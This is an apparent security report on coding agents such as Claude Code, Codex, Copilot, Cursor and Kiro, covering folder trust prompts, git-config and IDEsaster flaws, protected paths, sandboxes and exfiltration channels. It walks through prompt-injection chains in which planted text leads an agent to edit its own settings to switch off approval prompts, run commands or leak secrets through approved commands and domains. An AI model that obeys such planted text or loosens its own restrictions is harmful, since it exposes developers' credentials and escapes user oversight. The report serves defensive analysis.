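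Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. A developer who would not run the script on their own machine should open the project in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials. This advice is stricter than the wording of most trust prompts suggests, but it matches what happened in both tests and is close to what Anthropic says acceptance means.

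### Codex's separate review for hooks

OpenAI's Codex requires users to review a project's command hooks separately from trusting the project. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects the user had not trusted. From version 0.129.0, Codex skipped each command hook, even in trusted projects, until the user had reviewed its exact definition. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. Hooks that an organisation deploys through managed configuration are exempt.

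Codex computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the text of each hook definition and stores it. If somebody edits the definition, the hash no longer matches and Codex asks for approval again. A hostile commit therefore can't add a hook to a project the developer already trusted, or change an approved hook, without Codex asking the developer.

The fingerprint covers only the hook's definition. Suppose a project has a hook that runs `format.sh` after every edit. The developer reads the definition, perhaps reads the script too, and approves the hook. A later commit changes what `format.sh` does. The definition and its fingerprint stay the same, so Codex runs the new script without asking for approval again. Including the script in the fingerprint would catch this change, but not a change to another program that the script calls. The developer has approved a command whose effect depends on files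 that anyone with write access to the project can change.

Even so, the second review goes further than folder trust alone. Folder trust usually remains in effect after the files the user looked at have changed. Google says that Gemini CLI saves the answer and asks only once per folder. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes this as a trust persistence problem in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Crosley notes that direnv, an older tool that loads a project's environment variables into the shell, instead requires fresh approval for every new or changed file. This leads to more prompts, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

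In Datadog's test of Codex, OpenAI's second review did not cover the MCP server in the project's configuration. The server could start a program just as a hook could, but it needed no further approval once the user had trusted the project.

### Git settings that ran commands in seven agents

Git keeps a repository's private settings in a file inside its `.git` folder. A few of those settings name a program for git to run, for example to find changed files more quickly. Coding agents call git in the background when they open a folder, to learn the current branch and what has changed. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a disclosure of eight flaws in which these background calls ran a program specified in the repository.

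The flaws affected seven agents. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the program ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user signed in, and in Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke.

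An ordinary clone does not copy these private settings, so cloning a hostile repository does not expose the user to these flaws. The attacker has to deliver the folder as files with `.git` intact, for instance in an archive or on a shared drive. That makes the flaws harder to exploit than TrustFall, which works from a normal clone. But paddo (2026) points out in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that a client's archive or a colleague's folder is the sort of thing people hand to an agent.

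The next table combines accounts from The Hacker News and paddo, a developer who quotes Manifold's post at length. Claude Code appears twice because Manifold found two routes.

| Agent | State on 1 September 2026 | Vendor's response |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Codex | Fixed | Published three CVE records |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | Acknowledged it and published an advisory |
| Cursor | Fixed | Closed the report as a duplicate |
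| Claude Code, at start-up | Fixed in 2.1.196 | Closed the report as a duplicate |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Open in 2.1.252 | Closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket |
| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 | Accepted the report |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 | Closed the report as a duplicate of one marked "informative" |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 | Did not assess it after six contacts |

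OpenAI gives the clearest account of any vendor. In its record, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), it acknowledges that Codex collected information about repositories without switching off the setting in question. The company fixed this in Codex CLI 0.131.0 and in the desktop app, and advised anyone who had not updated to avoid archives and copied folders that preserve an attacker's git settings.

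The other two records concern only the desktop app. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers git hooks, which are scripts that git runs at set moments and are separate from the agent's hooks. Its discoverer reported it through the Pwn2Own hacking contest, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) dates the report to 2 June. The third flaw, described in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), caused the app to run a program when the user opened a folder, with no trust prompt. Its severity is 9.8 out of 10, against 7.3 for the others. That score assumes an attack over the network with no action by the user, which is hard to reconcile with the record's description, in which the user must open a prepared folder.

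The security company Sonar had already reported the same weakness in Claude Code, and Anthropic responded in version 2.0.34 (November 2025) by no longer running one git command before the trust prompt. The Hacker News reports that Manifold found the same start-up behaviour in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026. After the second fix, paddo tested version 2.1.259 with a harmless marker program in a folder that had never been trusted. The program did not run, but paddo tested only a headless run, not the cloud review command.

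Paddo infers from Manifold's wording that Anthropic now removes dangerous git settings each time Claude Code calls git, and argues that developers have to remember to do the same for every new feature. Apparently this wasn't done for the cloud review command. Holding back all git calls until the user trusts the folder would avoid that mistake, but it wouldn't protect users who accept the prompt. Removing the settings protects them too, so there is reason to do both. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code does wait in at least one case, using git to check whether a local settings file came with the repository only after the folder is trusted.

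A few weeks earlier, Manifold had found a related flaw in Cursor's command-line agent that worked with an ordinary clone of a repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that a repository could run commands before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even when the user had enabled it. Cursor fixed the early execution within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. A security team that relies on advisories to identify urgent updates would have missed this one.

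Manifold recommends checking `.git/config` before starting an agent in a folder that arrived as files. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* gives its rule of thumb that any setting naming a program can run that program.

### VS Code's Workspace Trust

Code editors faced these problems before coding agents did. Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust in VS Code 1.57 in June 2021, but VS Code still ran git in folders the user had not trusted. Version 1.63.1 fixed this later that year by waiting for the user's decision before running git.

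The largest difference from Claude Code is what a user can do before trusting a folder. As Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains, VS Code now opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner instead of asking a question at start-up. The developer can read and edit files, but VS Code disables or limits features that could let a project run code, including tasks, debugging, the terminal, many extensions and some of the project's settings. It asks for trust when the developer tries to use one of these features. By then the developer has had a chance to look through the files and has a specific reason to grant trust.

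VS Code's Restricted Mode also disables AI agents. Microsoft gives prompt injection as one reason, because an agent might read any file in the folder. A developer who wants an agent to assess a suspicious project in VS Code therefore has to trust the folder first. In Gemini CLI's restricted mode, the agent still works.

Once the user trusts a folder, VS Code's model offers little more protection than the agents' prompts do. The decision covers everything at once, including tasks that may run programs, and trusting a parent folder also trusts every folder inside it. Claude Code is stricter about nesting and shows the prompt again for a repository inside a trusted one. Microsoft also warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode. Adversa AI cites VS Code's prompt as an example of a general question that developers click through dozens of times a week, so copying the prompt would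 not answer its complaint. The restricted state that comes before the prompt is the useful part to copy.

### What Claude Code's prompt covers now

Anthropic has since addressed some of Adversa AI's criticism. The start-up prompt now lists a project's allow rules and extra directories, which protects against the slower TrustFall route if the user reads the list.

Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 does not include MCP servers or hooks in that list. Anthropic says that, since version 2.1.246, a different trust prompt, shown when a user moves a running session into an unfamiliar folder, has also listed the hooks and helper commands that the folder's settings would activate. A developer can therefore learn more by moving a session into a project than by starting Claude Code inside it. This difference is hard to justify because hooks run code in both cases.

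Claude Code used to show a red warning when a project file set `bypassPermissions`. Since 1 September 2026, according to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), it has ignored the value instead. The session then starts in Manual mode.

Anthropic says that when a project file sets the mode to `auto`, Claude Code ignores that value and uses the built-in default, not the mode in the developer's own user settings. That default is now usually auto mode. Taken literally, this means that a developer who has chosen Manual mode for every project could still start in auto mode in such a repository. Choosing the mode on the command line prevents this.

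### Managed settings as a remedy

Developers and companies that disagree with Anthropic about consent can restrict project servers themselves, without waiting for a new trust prompt. Adversa AI recommends using managed settings, which override a project's files, to turn off blanket approval of project servers and approve only those on an explicit list, or none. Individuals can do this too by placing a managed settings file on their own machine.

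Companies can send the settings from Anthropic's administration console or install them through their device management software. Claude Code does not combine settings from the two sources. Installing them on the device gives stronger protection, because the operating system can stop the user from editing the file.

Adversa AI also suggests setting a fixed list of allow rules in managed settings, but this alone would not achieve much, because Claude Code would merge the project's rules with the list. An administrator has to turn on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` for only the company's rules to apply. Separate managed settings can disable `bypassPermissions` and auto mode.

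These controls cover only the attack routes for which Anthropic provides a setting. Blocking project servers would have stopped TrustFall, but Datadog's Claude Code test used no server, and the git flaws came from commands that Claude Code itself ran at start-up. For protection against those attacks, a company depends on updates and on developers opening unfamiliar projects in environments without valuable credentials.

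## Agents that can edit the settings that restrain them

A folder trust prompt covers a project's settings at the time the user opens the folder. A coding agent can change those settings later, because many are stored in project files, which the agent is meant to edit. In 2025, several agents could do this without asking the user. An attacker could therefore put an instruction where the model would read it and have the agent write hostile settings, without having to put those settings in the repository.

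The attack takes five steps.

1. The developer trusts a project and gives the agent a task.
2. The agent reads text that an attacker wrote, perhaps in a source file, a web page or a bug report, and the model treats it as an instruction.
3. The model asks to edit a settings file. The program permits the edit without a prompt, as it does for other files in the project.
4. The program reloads the file and applies the new value, which might turn off approval prompts.
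5. The model asks to run a command that would have needed approval a moment earlier, and the program runs it.

The failure happens at step 3. The developer let the agent edit files so that it could work on code, but some of those files also control what else it may do. The folder trust prompt offers no protection here. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), of the security company Cymulate, point out in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* that prompt injection can happen at any point after the user has trusted the folder.

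### How Copilot could approve its own commands

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode could edit the settings that restrained it. *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, reports that the agent could write to project files in VS Code without approval, and that each change went straight to disk. Rehberger then looked for a project setting worth changing. He found an experimental one, included in the normal release of VS Code, that automatically approved every tool, including shell commands. It could be turned on in a project's `.vscode/settings.json`.

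Rehberger demonstrated the attack by planting an instruction in a source file and using Copilot's chat to work with that file. Copilot turned on automatic approval, which took effect immediately, and then ran a command that opened the calculator. He also tried an instruction written in invisible characters, which worked several times but was unreliable because models often refused it and VS Code usually flags such characters. Rehberger warned that the attack could spread like a virus, since an agent with shell access could add the same instruction to a developer's other repositories and push the changes.

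GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that Copilot saved each edit before the developer could choose to keep or undo it, so "keep" did nothing. Saving first was deliberate, because the agent works through several files step by step. VS Code also reloaded its settings and MCP server definitions after each change. In GitHub's own test, an instruction in a public issue led the agent to edit the user's personal settings and change how an MCP server started. That change opened the calculator before the researcher could review it.

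Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, later told him it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in its August security updates as CVE-2025-53773. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and the researcher Ari Marzouk seems to have found it independently.

The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a separate product, so a team that checked its software against the record would not have learned that VS Code needed an update.

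VS Code version 1.104, released on 11 September 2025, added a broader protection. According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now asks before it edits common system folders, files outside the project, or dotfiles, which are files whose names start with a dot and often hold configuration. Microsoft also renamed the automatic approval setting to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`, without carrying over existing values, and added a warning the first time the setting is used. Microsoft says that users had been turning it on without thinking enough about the consequences, and that some had wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands.

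Microsoft's advisory *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (November 2025) covers CVE-2025-62222, which let an agent get around the new check on sensitive files by creating a sensitive file instead of changing an existing one. A project with no settings file was therefore easier to attack than a project that had one. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux had a similar gap, CVE-2026-25725, because it did not make configuration files read-only unless they already existed. Microsoft published a second advisory with the same title on the same day as the first, for a flaw in how the edit tools validated file paths.

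Another path-handling flaw followed in June 2026. *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (stack.watch, 2026) describes it as a security feature bypass but doesn't identify the feature.

### IDEsaster and the editor's own features

Marzouk published a much larger set of flaws in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. The name refers to integrated development environments (IDEs), which are code editors with built-in tools for running and testing software. The Hacker News reports that he found more than 30 flaws over six months, 24 of which had CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said several attack chains worked against every AI editor he tested.

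Rehberger's attack changed a setting that governed the agent, while Marzouk's attacks used features of the surrounding editor, many of them older than coding agents. An editor may fetch a web address or start a program because a file in the project names it. The risk was manageable when developers wrote those files themselves or decided whether to trust whoever did. But an agent can write the same kind of file on a stranger's instructions after the developer has made that decision. Marzouk argues that vendors left the underlying editor out of their threat models and treated its features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years".

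The Hacker News describes three classes of attack.

| Class | What the agent writes | What the editor does next | CVEs |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Remote schema | A JSON data file that refers to a description of its format on the web | Requests that address, which can carry data | Cursor: CVE-2025-49150; Roo Code: CVE-2025-53097; Junie: CVE-2025-58335 |
| Editor settings | A setting that names a program | Runs the program | GitHub Copilot: CVE-2025-53773; Cursor: CVE-2025-54130; Roo Code: CVE-2025-53536; Zed: CVE-2025-55012 |
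| Workspace file | A file that groups several folders and has its own settings | Applies those settings, which can lead it to run code | GitHub Copilot: CVE-2025-64660; Cursor: CVE-2025-61590; Roo Code: CVE-2025-58372 |

These classes account for ten of the 24 CVEs, so the total is a better measure of how many products shared the same few weaknesses than of how many different weaknesses Marzouk found.

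In the remote schema attack, the agent reads a secret and then writes a file that causes the editor to send the secret out. Because the editor makes the network request, a rule against the agent's network commands doesn't block it. Guarding settings files would not stop the attack either, since the agent can use another kind of file. The Hacker News lists GitHub Copilot and Kiro as affected without a CVE, and reports that Anthropic addressed the issue in Claude Code through a security warning.

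In the editor settings attack, once a setting points to the attacker's program, the editor runs that program during its normal work, so the agent doesn't need to change its own permissions. CVE-2025-53773 covers both Rehberger's attack through automatic approval and Marzouk's attack through the editor. Anthropic again responded with a warning.

Marzouk used workspace files to bypass Microsoft's fix for CVE-2025-53773. He reported the bypass in a November 2025 post reproduced by Intruder, a security company that collects posts about vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed the bypass under CVE-2025-64660.

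The attacks on editor settings and workspace files work only if the agent can write files without approval, which The Hacker News notes was the default inside a project. The model must also follow the planted instruction. GitHub's researcher found that models often ignored such instructions at first, but he could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. Marzouk showed that the editors allowed these attacks, but not how often they would succeed.

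### Protected paths and the modes that lift them

Vendors have mostly responded with protected paths, which are files and folders that an agent may not edit without a further check, even when it can freely edit the rest of the project. Anthropic protects Claude Code's settings, including `.claude` and `.mcp.json`, along with git's files, the settings folders of VS Code and JetBrains editors, shell start-up files and the configuration of several build tools.

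Allow rules in settings files cannot approve edits to protected paths such as `.claude` in advance, because Claude Code checks whether a path is protected before it looks at the rules. In Manual mode, a user who has allowed all edits to `.claude` will still see a prompt, which includes the option "Yes, and allow Claude to edit its own settings for this session". A developer might choose this option to get help with one hook, and Claude Code would accept further edits to the folder during that session without asking, including any made in response to text on a web page.

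The session's permission mode decides what happens to an edit of a protected path.

| Claude Code mode | Edit to a protected path |
| :--- | :--- |
| Manual, `acceptEdits` | Claude Code asks the user |
| `plan` | The classifier decides if it is available, and otherwise Claude Code asks; if the session has `bypassPermissions` available, the edit goes ahead |
| `auto` | The classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses |
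| `bypassPermissions` | The edit goes ahead |

Most interactive sessions now start in `auto` mode, so a classifier model usually decides whether Claude may edit the files that restrain it. Starting Claude Code with the `--restricted` option prevents the classifier from approving these edits.

VS Code's `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove` setting now lets users choose which files an agent needs approval to edit. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, the agent can skip the approval prompt if the user has saved an approval for that exact file, turned on global automatic approval or selected the "Allow all" permission level. Autopilot mode also approves every tool. Sessions in a separate git worktree always use "Allow all", according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. A worktree keeps the agent's changes apart from the developer's own, but according to Microsoft's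 *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, it doesn't limit access to the rest of the machine.

VS Code's approval check covers supported edit tools, but an agent can also change a file by running a command. VS Code tries to detect commands that write files, though Microsoft calls this detection limited. By default, VS Code requires approval only for detected writes outside the project, and many of the sensitive settings are inside it. Under manual permissions, the user must still approve most risky commands, so the gap matters most to someone who has already approved a broad set of commands.

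### Why a fixed list stays incomplete

Amazon's VS Code-based editor, Kiro, has needed repeated fixes. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that Kiro kept its list of approved commands in a project settings file that the agent could edit without asking. AWS (2025) reports that version 0.1.42, released on 1 August 2025, asks for confirmation before the agent acts through Kiro's settings or MCP files, but only in Supervised mode.

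Kalendarov and colleagues then found that the agent could still write `.vscode/tasks.json`, which can define commands that run when a folder opens. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) lists version 0.11 as the fix. The next month, Smith (2026) reported in *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* that Kodem Security and Intezer had found that Kiro could rewrite the MCP file in the user's home directory and start a new server from it, without approval for either action. AWS fixed this as well.

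Different vendors also protect different files. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists `package.json`, which defines the scripts a JavaScript project can run, and the workspace files from Marzouk's research. Anthropic's list includes shell start-up files and several package managers' settings, but it omits `package.json`, those workspace files and `.codex`, where OpenAI's Codex keeps a project's settings. Rehberger pointed out in 2025 that developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent could loosen the restrictions on another. A list that protects only an agent's own settings would not prevent this.

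Adding the missing names to the list would help, but protecting some files would make the agent much less useful. Suppose a developer lets the agent edit code freely and run `npm test` without approval. The agent can change a test file and then run it, and the test can do anything the developer's account can do. Neither action touches a protected path. Requiring approval for every test file edit would bring back the prompts the developer wanted to avoid, and ordinary source files pose the same problem when something runs them.

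A file can be dangerous because it is saved where a program looks for tools to run. Kalendarov and colleagues found that Cursor's command-line agent on Windows could write an executable file into a project and later run it in place of the tool it was looking for. Cursor closed the report as "Informative", saying that findings that require a malicious program lack an attack vector. The researchers objected that the agent's own write tool had supplied the program. Cursor did not reply, and the flaw was still open when the researchers published.

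An agent may also be able to loosen its restrictions without editing any file. In `auto` mode, Anthropic's classifier blocks the model's attempts to type into the terminal window where Claude Code is running, because it counts this as the model changing its own permissions. It also blocks the model from starting another agent with approvals switched off.

Protected paths are still useful because they stop the simplest attacks and make developers review risky edits. Developers can use VS Code's approval setting or Claude Code's ask rules to protect files that their vendor left out. A stronger measure is for the tool to ignore a dangerous setting in any file the agent can write, so that the agent's edit has no effect. Claude Code now does this when a project file selects `bypassPermissions`.

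Code that the agent writes and then runs has to be restricted by a sandbox whose settings the agent cannot change. VS Code's sandbox still restricts terminal commands under "Allow all", but it doesn't cover every tool, and it allows outbound network access by default.

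## Approved commands and domains that can carry secrets out

An agent that cannot change its settings can still leak a secret if those settings already let it read the secret and send data off the machine. These two permissions, such as reading a key file and contacting a website, are often approved separately, and neither is enough to leak the secret on its own. The developer may have granted one months ago, and the other may come from the repository or be a vendor default.

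### Counting sources and channels

A hostile instruction needs a secret source that the session can read without a permission prompt and an outbound channel that it can use without one. The number of possible pairs is the number of such sources multiplied by the number of such channels, so there are no pairs if either number is zero.

Suppose a developer runs Claude Code in Manual mode without a sandbox. The session can read three secrets: `.env` and `deploy.key` in the project folder and, through an allow rule, an AWS credentials file in the home directory. Two more allow rules give it channels for sending data out. One covers `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network, and the other lets WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in tool for reading web pages, open any page on a public file-hosting site. The developer then adds the following rules one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

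| Rule added | Sources | Channels | Pairs |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None yet | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Deny reading `.env` | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deny `curl` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Deny WebFetch | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow an MCP tool that posts to a public issue tracker | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Most developers' machines hold many more secrets than a session has approved channels, so blocking a channel usually closes more source-channel pairs than blocking a source. With 20 sources and two channels, blocking one source closes two of the 40 pairs, but blocking one channel closes 20. This supports Willison's view that the outbound channel is the best place to intervene. For the same reason, a single new approval can reopen a way out for many secrets. The last rule in the table does this for both remaining secrets, although it doesn't mention either.

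A developer can use the count to decide where to add a rule, but it doesn't measure risk, because a thief needs only one working pair. The count is also accurate only if reading and sending are separate steps. `curl` can open a file and send it by itself, and a deny rule on reading `.env` may not prevent this. After the first deny rule, `.env` and `curl` could still form a working pair, making the true count five instead of four.

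A permission prompt closes an outbound channel only if the user would refuse a bad request. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions, so nobody can list exactly in advance which secrets the agent can read and which channels it can use to send them out. No single file contains both lists, so a reviewer who searches configuration text for dangerous pairs can miss them.

### Pre-approved commands that contacted the network

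MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-55284, describes a flaw in the commands Anthropic approved by default. Claude Code versions before 1.0.4 could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user, because of what the record calls an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get text into the model's context.

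Rehberger, who also reported the Copilot flaw described earlier, found this one after noticing that Claude Code read project files and ran some shell commands without asking. He found the list of approved commands in the program's code and had Claude look for any that an attacker could misuse, and it picked out four network diagnostic commands. When these commands look up a computer's name, the lookup can send that name to a server chosen by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns the domain can receive a secret placed in the name.

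These commands don't normally change anything on the user's machine, which may be why Anthropic considered them safe. But even if a developer had never written an allow rule, an attacker had four channels for sending out the contents of a project's `.env` file. Rehberger also extracted environment variables. Claude refused some of his early attempts, so its judgement gave some protection, but not enough to rely on.

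He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing the four commands from the list, so that a person would have to approve them. Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June, and the public record appeared on 16 August. According to the advisory text in GitLab (2025), installations with automatic updates received the fix, and Anthropic has since forced all versions before 1.0.24 to update.

The advisory doesn't list the commands that Anthropic removed. Anthropic's current examples of commands that run without a prompt include `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, but no network diagnostic tools. Users cannot edit the built-in list, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command on it.

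### A download counter on a pre-approved site

CVE-2026-54316 involved a website instead of a command. Anthropic had pre-approved WebFetch to open huggingface.co, where people publish AI models and datasets. According to MITRE's record of the flaw, the approval covered the whole site, including repositories that an attacker controlled. WebFetch could open any of those pages without a prompt, even if the operator had restricted the agent's tools with `--allowedTools`.

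Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads and displays the totals publicly, so an attacker could encode data in which files the agent fetches and read it from the totals. A counter conveys little information at a time, but an access key is short enough that it could be leaked this way.

*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security found this channel while testing Anthropic's agent for automated builds. Anthropic had already removed the agent's shell access in response to one of his earlier findings, which closed the channels that depended on shell commands but left WebFetch available.

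The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163. Hugging Face was therefore already approved when Anthropic corrected its list of safe commands in version 1.0.4, and it remained approved for about another year.

CVE-2026-54316 was harder to spot than another WebFetch flaw, CVE-2026-24052. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-24052 to Claude Code checking only the start of an address, so it could mistake an attacker's domain for a trusted one. Requiring an exact domain match would fix that flaw but not CVE-2026-54316, in which the agent really was contacting Hugging Face. Anthropic had to narrow the approval or remove it. The public record doesn't show which it did, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* attributes the flaw to a lack of path restrictions, which limit the pages of a site that an approval covers.

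The command flaw has a severity rating of 7.1 out of 10, and the Hugging Face flaw has a rating of 6.0. Their detailed scores differ only because the Hugging Face attack depends on particular conditions. Both records list the potential loss of confidentiality as high.

Meged advises security teams to look for every label a product applies, such as "safe", "read-only" or "pre-approved", and to check whether a later step relies on it more than the original decision justified. Information may still leak through a command judged safe because it doesn't change the user's files, or through a website approved for reading documentation.

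### Why rules on command text are fragile

A developer might try to close these channels with more precise rules. Anthropic's example is `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, a rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub. Claude Code compares the rule with the text of the command, so the rule fails to match if an option comes before the address, the address starts with `https`, or the command stores the address in a variable first. It also fails to match a request to another site that redirects to GitHub.

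A missed match is much more dangerous in a deny rule than in an allow rule, because the command continues to the remaining checks, where a broader allow rule or a permissive mode may approve it. A missed match in an allow rule usually just causes an unnecessary prompt for the developer.

Claude Code compensates for some of this by treating doubtful cases strictly, which prevents some accidental approvals. If a command begins by setting an environment variable, a deny rule still matches the rest of the command, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of known safe ones. Claude Code also asks for approval, rather than treating a command as read-only, if it can't fully parse the command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

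Blocking a single network tool has a similar weakness. Anthropic warns that restricting WebFetch doesn't prevent network access if the agent can run shell commands, because the agent can use `curl`, `wget` or another program to reach any address. Denying `curl` and `wget` still leaves git, package managers and any script that opens its own connection. In the earlier example, denying `curl` removed a channel only because the developer had not approved any other network command. If an allow rule had covered all Bash commands, the developer could not have listed every channel to deny.

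Anthropic suggests denying the usual network commands, letting WebFetch reach only approved domains, and adding a sandbox if the restriction has to hold.

### What the sandbox limits

A sandbox restricts a command while it runs, so it doesn't depend on predicting from the text what the command will do. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows. Anthropic says it covers shell commands and any processes they start, but doesn't work in native Windows sessions.

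By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. Its network traffic has to go through a proxy program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination's name against a list of allowed domains. Programs that ignore the proxy can't connect, and neither can those that use certain other kinds of traffic, including `ping`. According to this documentation, the current sandbox would block the kind of channel that Rehberger used.

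The sandbox would not have blocked the Hugging Face channel, because WebFetch runs outside it, as do the file tools, web search, MCP servers, hooks and various helper programs. Permission rules apply to the built-in tools, but hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. *Claude Code Desktop Flaw Let Malicious HTML Steal Developer Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Noma Labs found a flaw that let a malicious HTML file steal credentials and private keys through the desktop app's preview pane.

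By default, the sandbox also lets commands read almost the entire computer, including credential files. In its auto-allow mode, most commands run without a prompt because the sandbox is supposed to contain any damage. An agent may therefore read more secrets without asking than it could before the developer turned the sandbox on. This is acceptable if the network restrictions hold, but it makes it more important which domains are allowed.

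Suppose the developer in the earlier example goes back to the original six pairs and turns on the sandbox, but keeps both allow rules. If the sandbox blocks a `curl` command, Claude can ask to run it again outside the sandbox, and the allow rule for `curl` approves that retry without a prompt. WebFetch can still open the file-hosting site. To close both channels, the developer has to remove the WebFetch rule and either remove the `curl` rule or set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, which turns off the retry.

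Project files can also weaken the sandbox. A repository's settings may list commands to run outside it, which is useful for programs such as Docker that don't work inside. Those commands still go through the normal permission checks. Claude Code ignores the repository's list only when the sandbox is "admin-required". An administrator can make it so by turning off the retry in managed settings, and a developer can do the same for one session with the `--settings` option.

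Anthropic argues in its announcement of the sandbox that file and network restrictions depend on each other. A compromised agent could send out SSH keys if its network access were unrestricted. If only the network were restricted, the agent could still get access by altering something that later runs outside the sandbox. For the same reason, the sandbox blocks commands from writing to Claude Code's settings, git hooks and shell start-up files, even in folders where commands can otherwise write.

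### How domains get onto the list

The list of allowed domains starts empty. A user or administrator can add entries through the `allowedDomains` setting, and Claude Code also adds domains from WebFetch allow rules. When a sandboxed command tries to reach a new domain in Manual mode, the user sees a prompt. Choosing "Yes" allows the domain for the rest of the session, while "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a WebFetch allow rule for future sessions.

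An approval for one tool can extend to others in ways that aren't obvious when the developer grants it. A developer who lets WebFetch read a documentation site without asking also lets every sandboxed command contact that site, including programs that can upload files. Conversely, a developer who permanently approves a download server for a package manager creates a rule that lets WebFetch open pages there without a prompt.

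In auto mode, Claude instead lists the domains that each command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. An approval lasts only while that command runs, which leaves fewer standing permissions. However, this relies on a model's judgement when hostile text may be influencing the request.

In `bypassPermissions` mode, sandboxed commands can reach unlisted domains unless a stricter setting blocks them. One such setting, `strictAllowlist`, blocks every unlisted domain in all modes, and a repository's settings cannot turn it on or off. For organisations, `allowManagedDomainsOnly` similarly limits access to domains that the administrator has approved.

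### Why an approved domain can still be a channel

A list of approved domains controls which sites a command can contact, but not whose account receives the data. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for exfiltration. Developers need GitHub to fetch and publish code, but an attacker can have an account there too. The proxy normally doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can check only the site's name and can't distinguish an upload to the company's repository from one to a stranger's. Anthropic adds that code in the sandbox may be able to use an approved name to reach a different site. A company that needs stronger protection can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

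Some domains cannot be removed from the list of trusted destinations, including the one that provides the model. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which the security company Darktrace used stolen API keys to control Claude Code and moved a 1 GB file out through Anthropic's API. Blocking the API's domain would also have disabled a Claude Code installation that used the API.

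A developer who can't close a channel can instead remove the agent's access to secrets it could send through that channel. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to name each file or environment variable. The sandbox can then block access to it or, in some cases, mask it. Masking gives the command a placeholder instead of the real credential, and the proxy inserts the real value when the command contacts an approved site. If a hostile instruction causes the command to send the placeholder elsewhere, the recipient can't use it as a credential.

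Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic. The developer should specify which sites may receive each credential, because otherwise the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every domain in `allowedDomains`. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but must block credential files completely. These protections cover only sandboxed commands, so a secret file also needs a deny rule to keep the built-in file tools from reading it.

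Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine puts its file tools, WebFetch, MCP servers and hooks inside the same boundary. The developer can also keep unrelated credentials outside it. But the agent still needs a connection to the model and the project's source code, which may be confidential. Anthropic cautions that any data the agent can read can still leak if the isolated environment allows outbound network traffic.

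## Experiments with hostile instruction files

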